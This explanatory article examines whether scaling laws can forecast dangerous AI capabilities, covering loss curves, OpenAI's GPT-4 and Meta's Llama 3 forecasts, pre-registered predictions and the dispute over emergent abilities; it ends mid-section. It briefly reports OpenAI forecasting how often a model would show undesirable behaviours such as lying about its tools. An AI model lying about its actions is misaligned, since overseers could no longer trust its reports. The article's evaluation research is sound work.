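# Can scaling laws forecast dangerous AI capabilities, and how do labs choose what to forecast?

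## What a scaling law predicts

Scaling laws are formulas that relate an AI model's prediction error to the resources used to train it. Researchers fit them to small, cheap models and then estimate the error of a much larger model before it is built. A developer about to start a large training run would also like to know whether the finished model will be able to do anything dangerous, such as break into computer networks or help a novice make a biological weapon. Predicting this from a forecast of error takes several more steps, and each of them could fail.

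Developers have reasons to want such a warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It also notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Those developers were judging models they had already trained, and a reliable forecast would have let them prepare earlier.

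### Tokens, loss and compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Loss measures how far off those probabilities are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 10% gives 2.30, and 100% gives zero. Developers average this over many tokens, usually on text they kept out of training, and sometimes call the result cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

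An average loss of 1.00 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 37% (as a geometric mean). The number has little meaning apart from the text and vocabulary used to measure it, so a loss of 1.00 on computer code is not equivalent to a loss of 1.00 on novels. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which established these curves for language models, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a test set of web pages. It notes that some of the constants in its formulas depend on the vocabulary and so have no fundamental meaning.

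Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it at about six operations per parameter per token, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Two of the six are used to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^23 operations.

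Most of that goes into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes what the model does, through further training on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or rewards for good outputs (reinforcement learning). Elicitation is whatever people do to bring out the most a model can do, such as prompting it carefully, giving it tools, or training it further on a particular kind of problem.

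The scaling laws below describe pretraining, but the same report finds that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A forecast of pretraining loss therefore describes the model before much of that work begins.

### The formula

The usual form of the law is

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is loss, C is training compute, and a, b and c are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller runs. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the error that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI fitted this formula to forecast the loss of GPT-4, its 2023 model, and set the compute of the full run at C = 1, as OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains. The same convention makes for a simple invented example. Suppose a developer's curve is

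L = 0.6 + 0.4·C^(−0.05)

with the planned run at C = 1.

| Compute, as a share of the planned run | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 0.63 | 1.23 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.57 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.96 |

The curve is very flat. Ten thousand times more compute lowers the loss from 1.23 to 1.00, which raises the typical probability of the right token from 29% to 37%. In general, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, where α is the exponent without its minus sign (Zhao and Ren, 2026, *Foundations of the Scaling Law*). With α = 0.05, that is 2^20, or about a million. The exponent in the example is realistic. Kaplan and colleagues measured about 0.050 for compute, although they fitted a curve with no floor. They saw no sign of the trend bending at the upper end but noted that it must flatten eventually, since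 loss cannot fall below zero.

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, added the floor, the constant c, and interpreted it as an estimate of the data's inherent unpredictability. Even a perfect predictor can't fully predict text, because a sentence can continue in more than one way. The shrinking term estimates the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. They could fit the floor well for images, but couldn't estimate it meaningfully for natural language, even with the largest models of 2020.

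Suppose the developer doesn't know the floor and has only the two pilot runs in the table, at 1/10,000 and 1/1,000 of the planned compute. A curve with no floor can pass exactly through both points, and so can a curve with a floor of 0.9. For the full run, the curve with no floor gives a loss of 0.98, the true curve gives 1.00 and the curve with the high floor gives 1.03. The forecasts differ by only about 0.05, but the true curve is so flat that small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. It passes 1.03 at less than a quarter of the planned compute and doesn't reach 0.98 until nearly three times the planned amount. Whether an error of 0.03 matters depends on what the developer wants to infer from the loss.

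Compute is also a stand-in for two separate choices, the size of the model and the amount of data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with both:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and α and β are fitted exponents. E is the floor, the second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little training. Compute C is about 6ND, so on a fixed budget, reducing one penalty increases the other. The loss is lowest when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). With that split, both penalties shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which gives the formula in C alone. That simpler formula therefore assumes that the developer divides every budget well between size and data.

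Two teams fitted smooth curves to many training runs but reached different conclusions about how to spend extra compute. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of it into bigger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how adjustments to the model shrink over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models. To check their own result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests.

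Zhao and Ren describe a scaling law's exponent as a property of the model family measured, over the range measured. Changing the data or the training method can shift the curve. Even if neither changes, uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast as the planned run gets further in scale from the pilot runs. They recommend holding back some of the pilot runs and checking whether a curve fitted to the others predicts them. Researchers still disagree about how small the pilots can be. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites an earlier literature survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and those from small models unreliable. But its own experiments suggest that, with rigorous tuning, the laws hold even for models of a few million parameters, though extrapolating from them takes care.

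### Four things to forecast

The formula directly predicts only loss, which is an average over a whole body of text, so a large improvement on a small part of the text can barely change it. Suppose one token in 10,000 of the evaluation text concerns software exploits, and a larger model cuts the loss on those tokens from 2.0 to 1.0. The larger model would be much better at predicting text about exploits, but that improvement would lower the average loss by only 0.0001.

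Task performance is a model's score on a particular test. The score is often a pass rate, the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. A common forecasting method is to predict the loss, then fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a score. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that this discards information, since two models can have the same average loss but different patterns of error. They also note that, with scale, scores rise steadily on some tasks, level off on others and get worse on others (inverse scaling).

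A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, offer a rough definition of capability in general: a model can do X if it would usually succeed at X when it tried. A test score is not the same as a capability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, takes this point from psychology, where a questionnaire about extraversion is useful only if the answers correlate with extraverted behaviour. A mathematics benchmark can likewise mislead about mathematical ability, because the model may have been trained on the questions or its score may drop when the names in an arithmetic problem change.

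In tests for dangerous capabilities, people worry most about a low score, because it may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to elicit it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it successfully. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and lists better elicitation as an open research problem. A forecast of dangerous capability therefore has to cover what a determined person could get out of the model with tools and further training, which may be much more than the model shows on the first attempt.

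The last is tendency, or propensity, which is how often a model does something unprompted or in ordinary use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that could instruct someone in developing a bioweapon but refrains, so it has the capability without the tendency. Methods for measuring tendencies are less mature than those for capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes that evaluation has concentrated on capabilities, and that tendencies have lacked a formal model like those that relate a system's ability to a task's difficulty.

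*PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' scores for unsafe tendencies with their standing on LMArena, a widely used ranking of general language ability, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between ability and safety. This is one benchmark with its own way of scoring safety, so the exact figure is weak evidence. But if the correlation is roughly right, a developer with a perfect forecast of a model's general ability would still know little about what the model tends to do.

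### The argument in five premises

OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 report that a sense of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. The hope that scaling laws can supply this, for dangerous capabilities in particular, rests on an argument with five premises:

1. The developer can predict the loss of the planned model from smaller runs.
2. The developer can also predict the model's performance on a given task.
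3. The tests whose results the developer predicts track the danger.
4. The developer has chosen the right capabilities to test.
5. The answer comes early enough, and is precise enough, to change the plan.

The premise about task performance does not strictly depend on the one about loss. A developer can fit a curve to the pass rates of small models and extend it without using loss, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 on some programming problems. But at least one of the small models must sometimes succeed, or there is no curve to extend. If the large model then turns out to have an ability that the smaller models' scores gave no sign of, this is called emergence.

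The third and fourth premises are easy to confuse. If a developer forecasts scores on a set of hacking exercises, the third premise concerns whether success on those exercises goes with success against a real, defended network. The fourth concerns whether hacking was the right thing to worry about, or whether the next model's dangerous ability is one the developer has no test for. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has raised the latter possibility about his own company. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects further major capabilities to appear as loss falls, but said that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

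The fifth premise is that the developer can act on the forecast. Many developers have named capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which they say they will require stronger safeguards. A developer can act on a forecast that puts the planned model clearly below or clearly above a threshold, but a forecast with the threshold in the middle of its range does little to change the plan. An accurate forecast also changes little if it arrives after the chips are booked and the run has started, unless the developer is willing to stop. Hoffmann and colleagues note that it is typically feasible to train models of this size only once, which is why developers have to rely so heavily on pilot runs.

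## What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI made both kinds of forecast for GPT-4, using much smaller models to predict its loss and its pass rate on some programming problems. It published the predictions and the results in March 2023, and both predictions were largely accurate. But OpenAI could predict pass rates only for problems that the smaller models already solved some of the time, which seriously limits the use of this method to forecast dangerous capabilities.

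### The loss forecast

OpenAI couldn't tune the settings extensively on GPT-4 itself, so it needed software and training methods that work the same way at every size. When it launched GPT-4, OpenAI explained that it had rebuilt its training system over two years and trained GPT-3.5 as a first test run. Forecasting GPT-4's loss let OpenAI check this system. If the loss fell on the curve fitted to the smaller runs, the methods probably still worked at the larger scale.

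OpenAI trained small models by the same methods as GPT-4, using at most 1/10,000 of its compute. It measured their loss on its internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. It then fitted a curve with a floor to these losses and extended it to GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI made this prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any partial results from the run. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

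An error in the estimated loss floor could have made the forecast wrong, so its accuracy across a factor of 10,000 in compute is good evidence that a developer can predict loss from smaller runs. But this evidence comes from only one model and one kind of text. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, citing competition and safety, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the forecast.

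### Predicting pass rates

OpenAI wanted to predict something easier to interpret than loss, and chose HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short programs in the language Python. It trained models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute and found that their results roughly followed this law:

−E[log(pass rate)] = α·C^(−k)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of a model's pass rate on each problem, averaged over the problems (the E stands for this average), with the minus sign removed. A model that always succeeds gets zero, and worse models get larger numbers. On the right, C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants fitted to the small models. If C = 1 for the full run, α is the forecast for the full model.

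Suppose, to invent an example, that α = 0.5 and k = 0.2.

| Compute, as a share of the planned run | −E[log(pass rate)] | Typical pass rate (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000,000 | 7.92 | 0.04% |
| 1/100,000 | 5.00 | 0.7% |
| 1/10,000 | 3.15 | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.99 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 61% |

The second-smallest model succeeds almost 20 times as often as the smallest. The logarithm makes that improvement visible, whereas on an ordinary chart running from 0 to 100%, both models would look like failures. With the logarithm, all the points lie on one smooth curve, which a developer could fit using the four small models alone. The quantity is also similar to loss, but uses the probability of a working program instead of the probability of the right token, so it isn't very surprising that a similar formula fits. Averaging over many problems also helps, because OpenAI found that performance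 on a single problem occasionally gets worse with scale.

The drawback is that an average of logarithms is not the score people usually quote. Suppose a model solves nine problems 90% of the time and a tenth only once in 10,000 attempts. Its ordinary average is 81%, but the one hard problem pulls its geometric mean down to 36%. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average logarithm on part of HumanEval, not its published score of 67.0% on the test.

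### Which problems OpenAI could forecast

If a model never solves a problem, its measured pass rate is zero, which has no logarithm. OpenAI noted that very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate in practice, so it restricted the law to problems and models for which every model solved every problem at least once, given many attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest HumanEval problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them.

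OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished, using only information it had before training began. It published a chart for one group, the third easiest, where the prediction was very accurate. It reported in one sentence that its predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, and that the main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

OpenAI didn't explain that miss. One possible reason is that the formula for pass rates, unlike the one for loss, has no term for errors that more compute can't remove, so it implies that any model will approach 100% with enough compute. A few ambiguous instructions or faulty tests would keep the true rate below that. Small shortfalls also look large on this scale when the pass rate is high. For example, a model that scores 97% instead of a predicted 99% has three times the predicted value of −log(pass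 rate). A developer worried about danger can tolerate a forecast that is slightly too high on easy problems.

The forecast's bigger gap is on hard problems. OpenAI hypothesised that the law holds for every problem in HumanEval, but its method can't test this hypothesis on problems the small models never solve. Those are the problems most like a new dangerous capability. If none of a developer's pilot models has broken into a well-defended network, the developer has no pass rates from which to forecast whether the next model will. If the larger pilot models sometimes succeed, the developer could filter out the weakest models instead of the problem, but it would then be fitting the curve to fewer points over a narrower range of compute.

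### How little zero successes show

A pilot model that fails every attempt at a task may still have a true pass rate above zero. Suppose it fails 300 times out of 300. If its true pass rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% for a pass rate of 1%. By the usual statistical standard, testers can therefore rule out pass rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. As a rule of thumb, after n attempts with no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 straight failures, and lowering it to 0.01% would take 30,000.

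These small rates can lead to very different forecasts. One example uses the same law, with k = 0.2, and a pilot model with 1/1,000 of the planned compute.

| Pilot's true pass rate | Chance of 300 straight failures | Forecast pass rate for the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 31% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 10% |
| 0.0001% | 99.97% | 3% |
| 0 | 100% | none |

A developer who has seen 300 failures can't tell which row applies. The full model might succeed nearly one time in three, one time in thirty or never. The example also understates the difficulty, because it assumes that the developer knows k. In practice, the developer would have to estimate k from models that keep failing.

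Even the 1% success rate may be worrying, because someone who can make 300 attempts and recognise a success has a 95% chance of getting at least one.

More attempts would narrow the range, and they are easy to make on HumanEval because a computer can run and check each short program. Thirty thousand attempts at a long hacking exercise, or at a laboratory plan that a biologist has to read, would take far more work. Weak elicitation could still explain the failures, however many attempts the testers make.

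### Meta's forecast for Llama 3

Meta used a forecasting method that can use information from wrong answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team at Meta, 2024) describes how the company forecast its largest Llama 3 model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice grade-school science questions. Meta trained this 405-billion-parameter model with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and the pilot models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22.

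Meta first measured each pilot model's loss on the correct answers alone, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave them. It fitted a straight-line relationship between this loss and training compute, and extended the line to the compute of the planned model. It then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts the loss into the share of questions answered correctly. For this curve, it added models from its previous generation, Llama 2, which had used more compute than the pilots. The forecast only slightly underestimated the final model's score, although that model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest pilot.

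The first step doesn't require the model to answer anything correctly. A language model gives some probability to every possible answer, so raising the right answer's probability from 10% to 20% is a measurable improvement even if the model still picks a wrong one. The HumanEval pass rate, however, would stay at zero until the model produced a working program.

But the first step needs a known correct answer, so that the developer can measure the probability a model gives it. A multiple-choice test supplies one, whereas a hacker can break into a computer in many ways, and a model that gives little probability to one written solution may still find another. The second step needs examples of success to show how probability translates into correct answers. Meta could take these from Llama 2, whose largest version was trained with about 1/50 of the new model's compute, so the second step involved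 a much shorter extrapolation than the first. A developer would have no such data for the upper part of the curve if none of its existing models could do the task.

ARC Challenge was also an easy benchmark to forecast. GPT-4 had already scored 96.3% on it in 2023, and the largest Llama 3 model scored 96.9% after post-training. Near the top of an S-shaped curve, a large error in the first step barely changes the predicted score, while the same error in the steep middle could change it by tens of percentage points. The forecast's accuracy is encouraging, but Meta published it for this one benchmark, so it doesn't show that the method would work as well on a harder test.

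*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* shows forecasts changing a plan before training. Meta fitted curves to its pilot runs, calculated from them that the best size was 402 billion parameters, and built a model with 405 billion. It also used small models to predict how a large one would perform with different mixtures of training data, and chose the mixture partly from those predictions. In both cases Meta wanted the best model for its budget, but a safety forecast would also have to be made before training to have a comparable influence.

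### The promise to register predictions

OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that some capabilities were still hard to predict, giving the example of a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which GPT-4 had reversed a downward trend. It planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and hoped that this would become a common goal in the field. At the launch, OpenAI described the aim more loosely, as developing methods that would give society better guidance about future systems.

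Registration matters because a forecaster who publishes a forecast and its result together can choose, perhaps unintentionally, the test, the subset of problems and the curve that happened to work. OpenAI partly guarded against this by fixing its HumanEval predictions for GPT-4 before it could see the final result, but it doesn't claim to have registered them, or the loss prediction, before the run began. The forecasts also covered only one programming test and one measurement of loss, which don't amount to "various capabilities".

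Nine months later, OpenAI made forecasting part of its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It planned ongoing research on scaling trends for dangerous capabilities, because some precautions, such as stronger security, take time to put in place. Some of its commitments applied as soon as OpenAI forecast that a model would reach a given level of risk. In one illustrative scenario, staff discover a much better way of prompting a model. They update their scaling estimates and forecast that a new model will reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk within six months, when its training finishes. OpenAI then halts the model's development until adequate safeguards are in place.

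That is very close to the warning that scaling laws are supposed to provide. However, under the framework, forecasts went in a monthly report to an internal advisory group, the company's leadership and its board. The framework didn't mention a public register, so outsiders couldn't have checked whether the forecasts were accurate.

A limited search of later reports and system cards (the documents OpenAI publishes about a model's safety) found no capability prediction that OpenAI had publicly registered before a large training run. The company may have made such predictions privately, or published one that the search missed. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes OpenAI as still exploring what the model could do at release, and eager to see uses it might not have expected.

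The search did find that OpenAI registered predictions about undesirable behaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking, a 2026 model. OpenAI estimated how often the model would show each of 20 types of this behaviour, such as lying about its tools, once people were using it. It took conversations that users had held with earlier models, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the replies that showed each behaviour. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI fixed its estimates before looking at real usage data for the new model. It also applied the method to three older models whose results it already knew.

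*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that OpenAI's simulation for GPT-5.4 correctly predicted the direction of change for 92% of behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This shows that OpenAI can test a registered forecast, but the forecast covered tendencies rather than dangerous capabilities. The method also needs the new model to write the replies, so it can inform a decision about release but can't provide a warning before training.

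## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

OpenAI's law for pass rates works only on problems that the smaller models sometimes solve. On many other tests, one model after another has scored no better than chance until a larger one suddenly did well. If dangerous capabilities develop this way, a developer's pilot models could keep failing until a larger one succeeds. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how many of these jumps are real and how many come from the way testers score the models.

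### The evidence for sudden jumps

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a language model's loss is very predictable but its specific abilities are not. They compared this to forecasting, where the average for a season is easier to predict than the weather on a particular day.

One of Ganguli and colleagues' examples is three-digit addition by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. A developer would have had almost no warning of this jump until testing the 13-billion version. Arithmetic is harmless, but Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful abilities could appear in the same way, and that even after training, a developer may not know about an ability until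 someone happens to give the model an input that brings it out.

A few months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition that most later work uses. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a chart, the scores stay near chance up to some size and then rise well above it.

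"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of examples. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did much better. Word in Context tests whether a model understands how a word's meaning depends on the sentence around it. Given a single worked example, even the largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored no better than chance. GPT-3's developers thought the model's design might be the cause and suggested training one that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about five times as much compute as Chinchilla. The flat scores of the earlier models had given no sign that more compute would be enough.

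Some elicitation methods also work only in models above a certain size. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting) didn't beat ordinary prompting until models were trained with about 10^23 operations. A developer who tried this on smaller pilot models would have concluded that it was useless, and might have underestimated what the larger model could do.

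Different models can acquire the same ability at different scales. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 did better than chance after about 2 × 10^22 training operations, but Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23. Wei and colleagues expected that better training data could lower the threshold. A developer therefore can't assume that its model will acquire an ability at the same amount of compute as someone else's did.

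### All-or-nothing scoring

People who call an ability emergent usually mean that it appears sharply and at an unpredictable model size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring can cause both the sharpness and the unpredictability. In their account, models often improve smoothly, but the scoring gives no credit for partial success.

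Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If the steps are independent and the model succeeds at each with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^10.

| Success on each step | Average number of failed steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

If the rows are five models of increasing size, the biggest improvement on single steps, from 50% to 80%, adds only 11 percentage points to the score for the whole task. The improvement from 90% to 99% is less than a third as large but adds about 55 points. Someone who saw only the last column might think that the smallest model couldn't do the task at all and that larger ones had suddenly learned how.

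This also helps explain why OpenAI used logarithms in its forecast for GPT-4. The logarithm of p^10 is ten times the logarithm of p, so on that scale the ten-step task follows the same curve as a single step, multiplied by ten. The jump disappears, as long as testers can measure the low pass rates.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 and the related InstructGPT models by having them add four-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jumps became steady improvement. Under the strict score with more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts.

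Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests from which Wei and colleagues had taken many of their examples. More than 92% of the claimed jumps occurred under two scores, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the option the model rates most likely is correct. This percentage partly depends on how many BIG-Bench tests use those scores. They found more direct evidence by rescoring LaMDA's answers. Jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options. They also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image models by choosing a harsh enough score.

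Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. They agreed that exact matching could hide gradual progress, and found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the ordinary scores were still near chance. But they couldn't tell from the improving loss at what model size the scores would rise sharply. Strict scoring of the final answer also can't explain a sudden improvement in the intermediate steps.

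The ten-step formula assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, which is often untrue of real tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time on nine steps and 1% of the time on the tenth. Its average success per step is 89%, which would give about 32% for the whole task if all the steps were equally hard, but its actual chance is about 0.9%. If the next model learns the tenth step as well as the others, success on the whole task rises to 90%, while average success per step rises by about ten points. Whether a developer could have predicted this depends on how models learn the hard step, which the formula doesn't include.

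### Multiple-choice scores

The Brier score smoothed out LaMDA's jumps, but a smooth score can still be hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied this problem using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024).

A model gets a multiple-choice question right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other option. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 4% and the most likely wrong option 3%, with the rest spread over text that isn't one of the options. It gets the question right and scores one. A larger model gives the correct option 30% and the same wrong option 35%, so it scores zero, even though its loss on the correct answer is lower. To forecast the score, a developer would have to forecast the probability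 of each wrong option too.

On ARC Challenge, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared that probability only with those of the other options, the share fell to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score didn't raise it, and scoring answers as right or wrong lowered it further. The team suggests that researchers might be able to find scaling laws for the wrong options too, since the probabilities of right and wrong options are related as compute grows.

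Meta forecast Llama 3's overall score on the same benchmark quite accurately. This is compatible with the results on single questions, because errors on individual questions can cancel out over a whole test. But a developer worried about one particular dangerous task can't rely on averaging, so the single-question results are more relevant.

### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps in performance that all-or-nothing scoring doesn't seem to explain. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens. During training, they repeatedly tested the models on twelve English and Chinese benchmarks, and they plotted each score against pretraining loss instead of model size.

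On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematics problems), all three models performed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

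They also replaced accuracy on the two exams with the probability a model gave the correct option, which can reveal small improvements. That probability stayed flat, then began rising at around the same loss. The Brier score improved a little before that point, but a model can improve its Brier score just by spreading its probabilities more evenly across the options, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

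A developer could extend the curve only after some of its models had passed the turning point. Du and colleagues trained another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and all scored close to chance on the four hard benchmarks. This would be an unusually thorough set of pilot runs, yet the results didn't indicate what the larger models could do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, describe the problem as a structural break, where a formula that fits the curve on one side doesn't apply on the other.

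The turning point at 2.2 would be different with other training text or another vocabulary, so developers can't use it as a general threshold for danger. Some of the jump on the exams may also come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that attributes sudden improvements on MMLU to this. If so, a smaller model might already have some of the knowledge but be unable to give it in the required form. That would be a failure of elicitation, which a little further training might fix. This explanation doesn't cover the mathematics problems, which aren't multiple-choice, but Du and colleagues checked smoother measures only on the two exams.

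### Two runs of the same model

Most charts of emergence show one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues examined what happens when researchers train many copies of a model with the same data and settings but different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the model's initial parameters and the order of the data.

Researchers trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers, using examples up to 35 digits long, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that could handle the longer sums and those that mostly couldn't. The share in the successful group rose gradually with model size. But a researcher who trained just one model at each size might see a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds used in training. The jump would be real, since one model could do the task and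 the other couldn't, but it wouldn't mark a size that every model has to reach before it can do the task.

No copy below a certain size succeeded. Successful copies appeared abruptly at that size, but most copies could not do the task until the models were much larger. The copies still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced the strict score with a smoother one, based on each model's highest loss on any single token.

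They found something similar with Qwen2.5, a family of real language models. Retraining the models from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they randomly reset the upper part of the model and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored almost zero because they didn't give valid answers, while others scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. All 80 copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 25% or higher. The smaller copies' MMLU losses also fell into separate groups, but their training losses formed a single smooth cluster. A developer could therefore forecast such a model's training loss well and still not know which group it would end up in.

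In this case, a developer needs to forecast both the chance that a run will acquire the ability and how good it will be if it does. Suppose the chance is 5% at the smallest pilot size, 20% at a larger pilot size and 80% at full size. A developer who trains one pilot of each size has a 76% chance of seeing the ability in neither, even though the full model will probably have it. Training 20 copies of the smallest pilot would raise the chance of seeing the ability at least once to 64%. Training extra copies of a small model takes little compute compared with the full run, so this could provide a warning that a single pilot would miss.

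In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when individual models gain new abilities during training. They used Pythia, a set of models whose developers had saved copies throughout training, with ten seeds for each size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models tended to learn it earlier, though the timing varied from seed to seed.

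Baherwani and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to the correct next token, so all-or-nothing scoring could not have created the jump they found. The probability stayed very small for much of training, then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model. At the same time, several of the model's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier tokens it draws on, changed from spreading attention almost evenly to focusing on the relevant numbers. When the researchers put the new attention patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, that copy gained most of the ability.

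This is good evidence that some jumps happen inside the model. Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested the models on one piece of text at a time, but their findings also held in tests with several pieces. The tasks were very simple, though, and the models in both seed experiments were tiny by current standards. Training dozens of copies of a frontier model would be far too expensive, so researchers can't directly check whether its abilities vary as much.

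All-or-nothing scoring seems to explain many of the reported jumps, particularly on tasks with long answers, but not all of them. *Small-Scale Experiments* reviews the literature and similarly concludes that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. Sudden jumps are one of several irregular patterns, and Lourie and colleagues found smooth, predictable improvement on only 39% of the tasks they examined.

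### What the dispute means for danger

When the 2023 paper came out, Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable jumps in larger models. That conclusion is too strong for dangerous capabilities, even if every jump results from how the tests are scored.

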